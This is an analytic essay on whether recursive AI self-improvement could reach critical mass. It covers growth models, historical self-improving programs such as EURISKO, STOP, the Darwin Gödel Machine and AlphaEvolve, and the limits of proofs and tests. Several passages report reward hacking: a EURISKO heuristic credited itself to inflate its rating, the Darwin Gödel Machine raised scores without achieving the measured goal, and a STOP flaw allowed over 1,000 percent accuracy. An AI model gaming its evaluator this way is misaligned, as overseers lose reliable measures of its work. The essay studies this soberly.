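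For larger networks, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix with a row for each receiver and a column for each source. The network's reproduction ratio is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains across the network eventually multiply in each cycle. Sharing raises the ratio only if the links form a loop. If the second laboratory learns from the first but publishes nothing, the ratio is back at 0.6, no matter how much the second learns. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, three individually subcritical groups that share freely get from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, despite working at a 25 percent higher rate.

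Burtsev's units are research organisations and nations, so applying his result to modules extends it, although the algebra is the same. People in a laboratory can adapt almost any published idea to their own purposes, whereas a module can use only the kinds of improvement it has some way of accepting. The numbers for real modules might therefore be much lower.

The extension gives an exact version of the critical-mass idea. Suppose that an improvement in any module produces an improvement one-tenth as large in each of the others and none in itself. With n modules, the ratio is 0.1 × (n − 1). Improvements die out with five modules, where the ratio is 0.4, and grow with twelve, where it is 1.1, so there is a critical number of modules. But if each module can help only three others, the ratio is 0.3 whether there are ten modules or a million. The ratio may also stay the same if helping takes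 effort, since an optimiser that divides its time among ten modules has only a tenth of it for each. More complexity raises the ratio only if it brings more useful connections per module without making each connection proportionally weaker.

### After the crossing

A ratio above one means that small gains grow, but it doesn't determine the shape of the growth that follows. A common way to study this is an equation for the rate at which some measure of capability, A, increases:

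rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here k is a constant that sets the speed, and p, the growth exponent, describes how the pace of improvement changes as the system gets better. If doubling A doubles the pace, p is one, and if the pace more than doubles, p is greater than one.

The following table shows how long A takes to double if it starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year.

| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Type of growth |
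|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Linear |
| ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Quadratic |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

If the exponent is below one, A can still grow forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the exponent is above one, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model is called singular growth.

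The exponent is closely related to Burtsev's ratio. Ord describes an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, in which the output of research depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. Doubling the researchers less than doubles the output, because they duplicate some of each other's work, and a power λ (lambda) expresses this. A second number, β (beta), expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let AI do all the research and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Every gain in efficiency then acts like an increase in the number of researchers. If computing power stays fixed, the result is

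p = 1 + λ − β.

The exponent is above one exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from an improvement outweighs the extra difficulty. Burtsev's ratio compares the same two effects, and in this case it equals λ/β. With the values 0.6 and 0.5 from the earlier example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Growth with an exponent of 1.1 accelerates slowly at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth still takes more than half a year, and the model reaches infinity after about 15 years. How large λ and β are in real AI research is an empirical question.

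### The time round the loop

In the equation with a power of A, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this isn't true of feedback in general. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, growth is super-exponential, so it eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. This formula might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and the productivity of each one rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord concedes that this case is narrow and that a little duplication of work could easily rule it out. His stronger argument concerns the generation time.

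The equation treats improvement as a continuous flow in which every gain immediately speeds up further improvement. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing, training and testing a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by its own square each year. At the end of each year it is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is extremely fast, but A is always finite. With the same numbers, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year, when the stepped version has only reached 2. A stepped version stays finite whatever the formula for the gain per step, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

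Singular growth therefore requires the generations to get shorter. Ord proves that two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient: the generation times must add up to a finite total, so that the system gets through infinitely many generations by some date, and A must grow without limit over those generations. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the first condition. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if A increases enormously in every generation. If the nth generation takes 1/n² years, the total is about 1.6 years, and growth is singular even if A increases by only one unit each time.

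Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a process of this kind in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work of designing faster computers and run on the computers they design. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the AI designers work twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes half a year, and so on. The total is

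2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and by then the AI designers are infinitely fast. Ord lists the obstacles: each doubling of chip speed has needed more labour and more capital than the one before, there are physical limits to computing, and a factory needs time to produce a new generation of chips however quickly somebody designs it.

A minimum generation time is enough to remove the singularity from Solomonoff's sequence. Suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years in all. The sixth would take about three weeks without the limit, so it takes a month instead, as does every later doubling. Growth is then only exponential, at a factor of about 4,000 a year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects that any super-exponential growth would by default fall short of singular growth.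 This counts against models that reach infinity, but not against the critical-mass claim, which only requires improvement to keep going. It also gives little reassurance about the risks because, as Ord points out, a simple tenfold speed-up would deliver ten years of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

Generation times in AI research vary widely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the code that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Of these three loops, the last most resembles a set of modules improving one another's code. But it changes only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research, and Ord thinks it is very unlikely to take off unless the model inside the scaffold also improves.

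### How the measure affects the curve

Improvement has no natural unit, unlike a chain reaction, in which physicists can count neutrons. For example, chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore roughly exponentially in those odds. Both descriptions are correct, and it isn't clear that either is more natural. The growth exponent therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of scale, and growth that is super-exponential on one scale can be exponential on another. Ord notes that singular growth is more robust to this choice, because if a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm.

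Even a true singularity may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose A is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable next March, A becomes infinite then, but the share of correct answers only rises to 100 percent. Ord sees the same problem in the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR, which rates an AI system by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. So a singularity in the loop's own score would not establish premise 5 of the critical-mass claim, that general intelligence is what grows.

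It is also hard to tell from limited data whether growth is heading for a singularity. Suppose a measure A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continues, A grows roughly as e raised to 0.05 times the square of the number of months, which is finite on every date, even though the early data look like the approach to a singularity. Whether growth is singular depends on the entire future relationship between capability and the pace of improvement, so Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can settle the question without strong assumptions about that relationship. Fermi could extrapolate to layer 56 because he knew the physics that shaped his curve, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

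### Where the growth ends

Ord thinks a rapid rise in AI capability might plausibly go through several phases. At first, human research drives ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall from human towards machine timescales and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and levels off. On this view, the super-exponential phase is a transition between two exponential ones, so a model of singular growth could describe it well for a while and then fail completely.

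Several things could limit how far self-improvement goes. There may be a limit to intelligence itself, or to the intelligence that silicon chips or neural networks can produce. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Limitations of the AI that started the process could also stop it before it reaches any of these limits. But the existence of a limit doesn't guarantee safety. When people dismiss worries about an intelligence explosion because every such process runs into a limit, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that a bullet has a maximum speed too, and it still pierces skin. The critical-mass claim also requires the limit to be above general intelligence, which the bullet comparison doesn't show.

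## Self-optimising programs that have been built

The first half of premise 2 is that the loop can change the parts that do the improving. For more than half a century, people have built programs that improve themselves in some way, each with parts it could change and parts it couldn't. How long the gains lasted depended largely on which parts the builders left fixed.

### A compiler that compiles itself

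A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. An optimising compiler also rearranges a program to make it faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if the result is the same every time. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often write one in the language it translates, so it can compile itself.

Suppose programmers write a new optimising compiler and compile its source code with an old compiler that doesn't optimise. The result, version 1, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler didn't optimise it. The programmers then use version 1 to compile the same source code again. The result, version 2, produces the same output as version 1 but runs faster, say by 20 percent. Repeating the step with version 2 gains nothing, because version 2 translates the source code into the same machine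 code as version 1 did, so version 3 is identical to version 2. The standard build procedure for GCC, a widely used free compiler, uses this as a test. It builds the compiler three times and reports an error if the last two versions differ.

The gain comes only once because the compiler's speed doesn't affect the quality of its output. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) says that an optimised compiler "may compile faster, but it cannot compile better". Its machine code changes, but its optimisation rules stay as the programmers wrote them. For the compiler to gain another 3 percent on the second pass, as in Yampolskiy's example, its speed would have to affect the quality of its output. This would be true of a compiler that searches for optimisations under a time limit, since a faster version gets through more of the search. Even then, it could find only the kinds of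 optimisation it had been programmed to look for.

### AM and the limits of fixed heuristics

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he completed at Stanford in 1976, looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with concepts from finite set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some heuristics to propose what to examine or how to vary a concept, and others to rate how interesting the results were.

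*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on AM's successor, explains how this worked. AM represented a concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether an object was an example of it. For "set of sets", the program checked that the object was a set whose members were all sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" to get a test for lists of lists. It could then look for examples of the new concept and patterns among them, and use the concept to build others.

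Starting from sets, AM reached numbers and arithmetic, then prime numbers and divisibility. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of his thesis, Lenat counted about 200 new concepts, of which he considered about 130 reasonable to explore and two dozen significant. AM also defined a class of numbers with unusually many divisors, which was new to Lenat, though the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied it in 1915. AM also produced some very bad ideas. For example, after it rated composing operations as interesting, it composed composition with itself, then did the same to the result. This produced an almost useless operation that takes five other operations as inputs.

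AM's progress stopped after those two steps up from set theory. Lenat blamed a lack of heuristics for making new heuristics more than a shortage of computing time. AM could invent number theory but had to explore it with the rules it started with.

### EURISKO, where heuristics rewrote heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, addressed this by storing heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could examine and change another. In one case, a heuristic flagged another to be made more general because it had often succeeded. A third then replaced "and" with "or" in the condition that decided when the flagged heuristic might be relevant. The new version came up far more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions. That rule became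 a permanent part of the program, so a failed attempt to improve one heuristic changed how EURISKO improved others later.

EURISKO's best-known success was in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, where players of the space wargame Traveller designed fleets on a fixed budget, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most of the other players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 tournament. The organisers then changed the tournament rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new design. Many of its specific design rules had become useless, but its general ones still worked, such as a preference for designs that are almost extreme.

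But Lenat was part of this loop. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets, and after roughly every 12 hours he went through its output, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. He also said EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the game's rules, which would have little use in real naval design.

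Its results elsewhere were mixed. It designed a compact three-dimensional circuit element that performs two logical operations at once. In elementary mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts, 11 of which were valuable new heuristics. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. When it worked on its own code, it discovered that a quick test for equality could sometimes replace a slower one. This occasionally improved the program, but most replacements caused bugs. Its attempts to rewrite its control code, which decides what to work on next, always caused bugs.

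One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. They found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could have tampered with any safeguard in the ordinary code too, so the team created a small protected area that the rest of the program could not modify. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed, and EURISKO deleted it among the first.

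### Lenat and Brown's diagnosis

Lenat first thought that AM had needed only better heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) instead emphasises how the programs represented ideas. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program for one mathematical concept often gives a program for another sensible concept. AM benefited from this, though no one had planned it.

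The advantage disappeared as AM went on. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to long definitions rarely made sense. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because each had a condition and an action that could each run to more than a page of code. When Lenat applied AM's methods to them, the results were terrible "time after time". He made progress by dividing heuristics into many short labelled entries, one for each type of condition or action. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple changes began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO could also define new kinds of entry, and it needed about one for every seven new heuristics.

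This counts against a simple version of the critical-mass idea. As AM became more complex, each further improvement became harder to find, because its methods of change stayed the same while the things they had to change got bigger. In Burtsev's terms, σ rose and the reproduction ratio fell. Lenat's remedy was a better language for the program to work in, and people did much of the design work.

Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the promise of AM went unfulfilled, as no generation of super-mathematician programs followed it. Lenat moved on in 1984 to Cyc, a long project to write down everyday knowledge in a form that computers can use. A defender of self-improvement can reply that AM and EURISKO changed code without much grasp of its purpose, so they needed pieces of code so short that even clumsy changes often worked. Large language models can read a long program and make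 a deliberate change to it, which removes this particular obstacle.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early test of this reply is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built around GPT-4 (*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, 2023). It starts with a short program called the improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts the language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. The problem was to predict the labels of bit strings from examples, some of them mislabelled.

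With GPT-4, the average score on fresh problems rose from about 61 percent over the first few rounds. GPT-4 suggested known search strategies, such as keeping several good solutions and combining them, and a few that people had applied to language models only after the end of its training data. An improver from the fourth round was also tested on five other problems and beat the original on all of them. On one logic problem the score rose from 21 to 75 percent, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

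With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure lowered the average score. Only 12 percent of the runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 percent or more. A typical mistake by GPT-3.5 was proposing random edits to a program's text. These edits did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer code of the improver, which then had to produce its own next version. Feedback can therefore amplify errors as well as gains, and in this experiment the outcome depended on the strength of the model.

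The experiment shows that a model has to be good enough for its changes to help on average, or the loop makes the program worse from the first step. A critical mass would also require each improvement to lead to another at least as large, and a few rounds with one successful model are too few to show whether that happens. Language models have also become much stronger since 2023, so the failures of GPT-3.5 are little evidence of what current models can do in such a loop.

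Zelikman and colleagues don't regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes. They also point out that an improver can get better at the test problem without getting better at improving itself. A flaw in an early version made the score unreliable, allowing a program to achieve an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

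Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, try to test their system on the skill it needs to improve itself. The system is a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. Changing its own scaffold is a coding task, so the researchers assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tests will also be better at changing itself. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tries changes and measures the results.

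The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on one of them. In the run's most successful lineage, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising further.

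After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on a subset of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Typical changes were an editing tool that replaces specific text instead of a whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best. The system also sometimes raised its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

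A control experiment shows that some of the improvement came from feedback. The researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so the editor itself never improved. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Better agents therefore made better changes, at least on these tests. The Polyglot result is weaker evidence for this, because the agents used one language model to edit themselves and another to take the test.

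The feedback was still modest. On SWE-bench, the best score rose by an average of less than half a percentage point per iteration, and the run took about two weeks and used a lot of computing power. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve, but they say that the language model limits what the system can achieve. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. When the researchers ran the best agent's code with other models, its SWE-bench score ranged from 33 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

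### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs that people give it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, uses language models to vary the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. The user also writes the problem statement and a simple first program. Setup can be slow. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

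*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication among the uses of AlphaEvolve. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the work of training a language model, so AlphaEvolve could speed up the training of the models it runs on. In its own report, Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces for Google's chips. This made the operation 23 percent faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models inside AlphaEvolve, by 1 percent.

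This loop reaches further than the Darwin Gödel Machine's because it affects how the model itself is made. But it is weak, because a saving of 1 percent lets Google train only a very slightly better model for the same money. To sustain the loop without other help, the new model would have to find another saving at least as large that the old one could not have found. There is also a limit to how fast a given chip can multiply matrices. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said they would take months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve, which its engineers would build.

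The general method doesn't depend on Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open alternative that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several later systems that build on the Darwin Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This addresses a weakness in the earlier design, since an agent that is good at coding tests may still produce poor successors. The rating is also closer to a reproduction ratio, although it measures the descendants' scores and not how much further improvement each improvement causes. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's inventors proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the rating's true value would be enough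 to imitate the original Gödel machine. In practice, a system can only estimate that value from the descendants produced so far.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn from more than one failure at a time. The agent can also study how one from another line of descent handled the same task, so good ideas can spread between lines. This resembles the sharing between laboratories in Burtsev's model. The researchers prove that their method converges faster than its predecessors if each change adds a fixed amount to an agent's performance, regardless of the agent's other changes. Under that assumption, the method reaches the best available design sooner, but the proof gives no reason to think that better designs will keep becoming available.

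*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. It also lists a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, apparently the Mendel Gödel Machine, which scored 78.3 percent on a set of the same name and 93.3 percent on Polyglot, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The rise from the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 percent may partly reflect the different language models these systems use, since the newer models were better at coding before any self-improvement began. With 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so chance alone can easily move a score by five points. The scores show that such systems can now produce very capable coding agents, but they do not show that the feedback in the loop has become stronger.

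### Gains within a fixed frame

The table compares the programs by what they could change and who or what judged the changes.

| Program | What changes | What stays fixed | What judges | Gains seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Its machine code | Its optimisation rules | Nothing | One round |
| AM | Mathematical concepts | Heuristics | Built-in interest ratings | Two levels above set theory |
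| EURISKO | Concepts and heuristics | A protected core | Ratings, simulations and Lenat | Two tournaments; few in mathematics |
| STOP with GPT-4 | Scaffold | Language model | Score on test problems | First few rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Language model and selection rules | Coding benchmarks | Through 80 iterations |
| AlphaEvolve | User's program | AlphaEvolve's design | Usually the user's evaluator | 1 percent off Gemini's training time |

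These programs usually improve until they reach the limit set by their fixed parts. The evidence is clearest for the compiler, AM and the control version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where gains stopped or shrank. The full Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run, so nobody knows how far it would have got. Its language model must set some limit, but that limit could be well above 50 percent.

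Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a process able to improve other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for an explosion) when applied to itself. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the chance of progress at a human-like pace "unbelievably low". The programs built so far look more like flatlines than explosions, but they test his argument only weakly, because in each case people applied the process to a small part of itself.

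### Bringing the fixed parts into the loop

Some parts of these programs that used to be fixed can now change, which is the best reply to this pattern. Zhang and colleagues kept their language model frozen because training one is expensive, but they propose letting a future version rewrite its own training code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent, that can also change the procedure they use to make changes, with gains in several fields. In 2021, the researcher Luke Metz and colleagues built a learned optimiser, a neural network that adjusts the weights of other networks, and used it to train itself. Language models now also help with research inside the companies that make them, though people still direct that work.

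The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a little evidence for the reply. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not help the original agent, which scored 19 percent instead of 20, but it raised the evolved agent's score from 50 to 59.5 percent. A loop that improved both the model and the scaffold might therefore gain more than two separate loops. But this is one comparison on 200 tasks, and with o3-mini the evolved scaffold added only ten points.

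A program that can edit more of its own code still depends on some outside resources. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes what a system can rewrite from the resources it draws on. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents' code, but it gets answers from a language model, files from software repositories and feedback from tests. A system that also rewrites its own procedure for making changes still needs such resources. Practising on records of its past work, as one recent system does, can help it use that experience better, but the records contain no new feedback from outside. Mahoney's limit applies here too, though AlphaZero gained skill despite it. The need for model calls and tests matters more in practice, because they take time and money in every round.

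Including the model in the loop would also make each generation take longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks because each one needed only new code and some tests. If each successor required training a large new model, the same number of generations would take years, unless the system learned to judge a training method from small, quick experiments. Each generation would have to bring a much larger gain to make up for the delay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that systems capable of recursive self-improvement did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026).

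Builders have good reason to prevent a self-improving program from changing the part that evaluates its results, as Lenat found with EURISKO's ratings. Rewriting the evaluator may be easier than improving anything else.

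## Telling an improvement from a mistake

Even if a program doesn't modify its evaluator, the evaluator can be wrong. The second half of premise 2 is that the loop can tell improvements from mistakes. A loop that can't will keep some harmful changes, and those can spoil later changes too. A program can check a change by requiring a proof that it is worthwhile, or by trying it and measuring the results.

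### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The program has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and earns rewards, and a proof searcher. It also stores axioms, or statements it takes as given, that describe its hardware, its starting code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which measures expected future reward after accounting for the computing resources used. The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program and a proof that running it now gives more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

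Under this rule, the machine must prove that a rewrite is better than keeping its current code and searching for a better rewrite, so it does not settle for the first small gain. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. But the theorem applies only to changes the machine makes, and it may never make any. A provably good change can also do harm if the axioms describe the world incorrectly.

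The search could take too long to be practical. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and gives longer ones an exponentially smaller share of the time. If the program that would find the proof is 100 binary digits long, its share is about one step in 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, its first step would come after some 40 trillion years. Schmidhuber notes that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce such delays, but the original searcher has to find the first proof.

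Some useful changes have short proofs. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes. In the three-module loop, the optimiser could prove that moving a calculation out of a loop saves time and leaves every result unchanged. But most changes that are this easy to prove useful only make a program do the same thing with fewer resources. The value of a change that makes the search program more inventive depends on rules that nobody has found yet. To prove that a new training method produces a better language model, the machine would need axioms about the training text and the tasks the model will face, and nobody knows how to write those.

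Yampolskiy raises a more general obstacle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves intelligently. Schmidhuber replies that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime, whereas the theorem concerns infinitely many cases. He is right that the theorem doesn't stop a machine from proving things about particular programs. The machine can skip changes it cannot assess, but these may include most of the valuable ones.

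Progress in software verification and language models has renewed interest in this approach. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems accept only changes that come with proofs, so that people can still establish properties of the whole system. Proving that a change preserves a stated property is easier than proving that it makes the system more intelligent.

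### Why a proof system cannot vouch for its successor

The Gödel machine has a further problem if a rewrite changes its proof searcher. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the natural way to justify the rewrite is to show that everything the new version proves is true. Logicians say that one system trusts another about a statement if it can prove "if the other system proves this statement, it is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The same limit applies to trusting a successor that reasons in the same way.

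Let φ be any statement, such as "this rewrite is safe", and suppose the system can prove that if it can prove φ, then φ is true. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then φ is true".

1. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable, and the system can work this out.
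3. Because the system trusts itself about φ, it concludes that if L is provable, φ is true.
4. That is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, φ follows by step 3.

The system has proved that the rewrite is safe without examining it. If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

The difficulty arises only when the old version has to approve the successor's decisions in advance. If the successor hands over each proof, the old version can check it line by line. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that helps to prove theorems but never acts, and a machine that may rewrite only some parts of its code. Both avoid the problem, but the old version or the fixed code stays in charge. In *Vingean Reflection*,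 Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself, whose individual decisions it could not predict.

A system can also trust a successor with weaker axioms. But then each generation has to be weaker than the last, and in the usual hierarchy of such systems the line ends after finitely many steps, however strong the first system is. Von Neumann set out to overcome the same decline, measured in number of parts rather than logical strength.

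Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named the problem the Löbian obstacle and found technical ways round it. In one, each system trusts the next under a condition that holds in every individual case, although the system cannot prove that it always holds. One version of this leads the system to believe that standard set theory contradicts itself. Another approach uses a counter of unknown size that drops by one with each successor, and a system trusts its successor's proofs as long as the counter is above zero. From outside, the counter can be as high as anyone likes, but it's unclear what it would mean to the system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they have only partly solved the underlying puzzles.

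An agent that trusts its later versions too much can fail in a different way, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or make sure that a later version does, so it need not press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that in one formal model, naive designs either fail in this way or cannot approve even obviously safe changes.

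Löb's theorem applies to proof, and an agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid it. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Even if the reasoner doubts a statement now, it assigns the statement a probability of at least about 95 percent on the assumption that it will later assign it more than 95 percent. This guarantee holds only in the long run, and the method needs far too much computation to be practical.

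*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that an agent that chooses a complete plan by its expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the outcome depends only on its outward behaviour. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, the first proof assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". The paper describes its results as sketches. The theorems also concern an agent that is content to stay as it is, whereas a self-improving loop has to change.

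People often manage without the kind of certainty that Löb's theorem rules out. Programmers, for example, use each new version of a compiler without a proof that it is correct. But small risks of error add up over many changes. If each rewrite has an independent 99.9 percent chance of preserving a system's goals, the goals have a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Löb's theorem is a less serious obstacle to the critical-mass claim than it looks, since a loop can improve without proofs. But it is a real problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that the result is safe.

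### Judging by tests

A loop can get worse even with a test that sounds good. Suppose the search program in the three-module example proposes 1,000 changes, 50 good and 950 bad. If the test passes 90 percent of the good changes and 10 percent of the bad ones, the loop accepts 45 good changes and 95 bad ones. Only about 32 percent of the accepted changes are good, even though a good change is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one. If each good change helps as much as each bad one hurts, the system gets worse overall.

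The loop breaks even when it accepts as many bad changes as good ones. If it accepts 45 good changes, it breaks even when 45 of the 950 bad changes also pass, a false-pass rate of about 4.7 percent. The loop gets worse above that rate and improves below it. This is a real threshold in the quality of judgement, but a loop can be on either side of it at any level of complexity. A loop that improves is not necessarily supercritical, because each gain might still lead to a much smaller one.

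The threshold also depends on what share of the proposals are good. The false-pass rate has to be below 0.9 percent if only 1 percent of them are good, but it can be as high as almost 22.5 percent if 20 percent are. The size of the changes matters too, since a rare change that ruins the whole program can outweigh hundreds of small gains.

A second test can help a great deal. If a change must pass two independent tests like the one in the example, the loop accepts an average of 40.5 good changes and 9.5 bad ones, so 81 percent of the accepted changes are good. But both tests may miss the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on introspection, cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models can often recognise their own output, and that models better at this also favour it more. If the same model proposes a change and judges it, its judgement may add little.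 Keeping an archive of old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, lets a system undo a mistake, but only if it later notices it.

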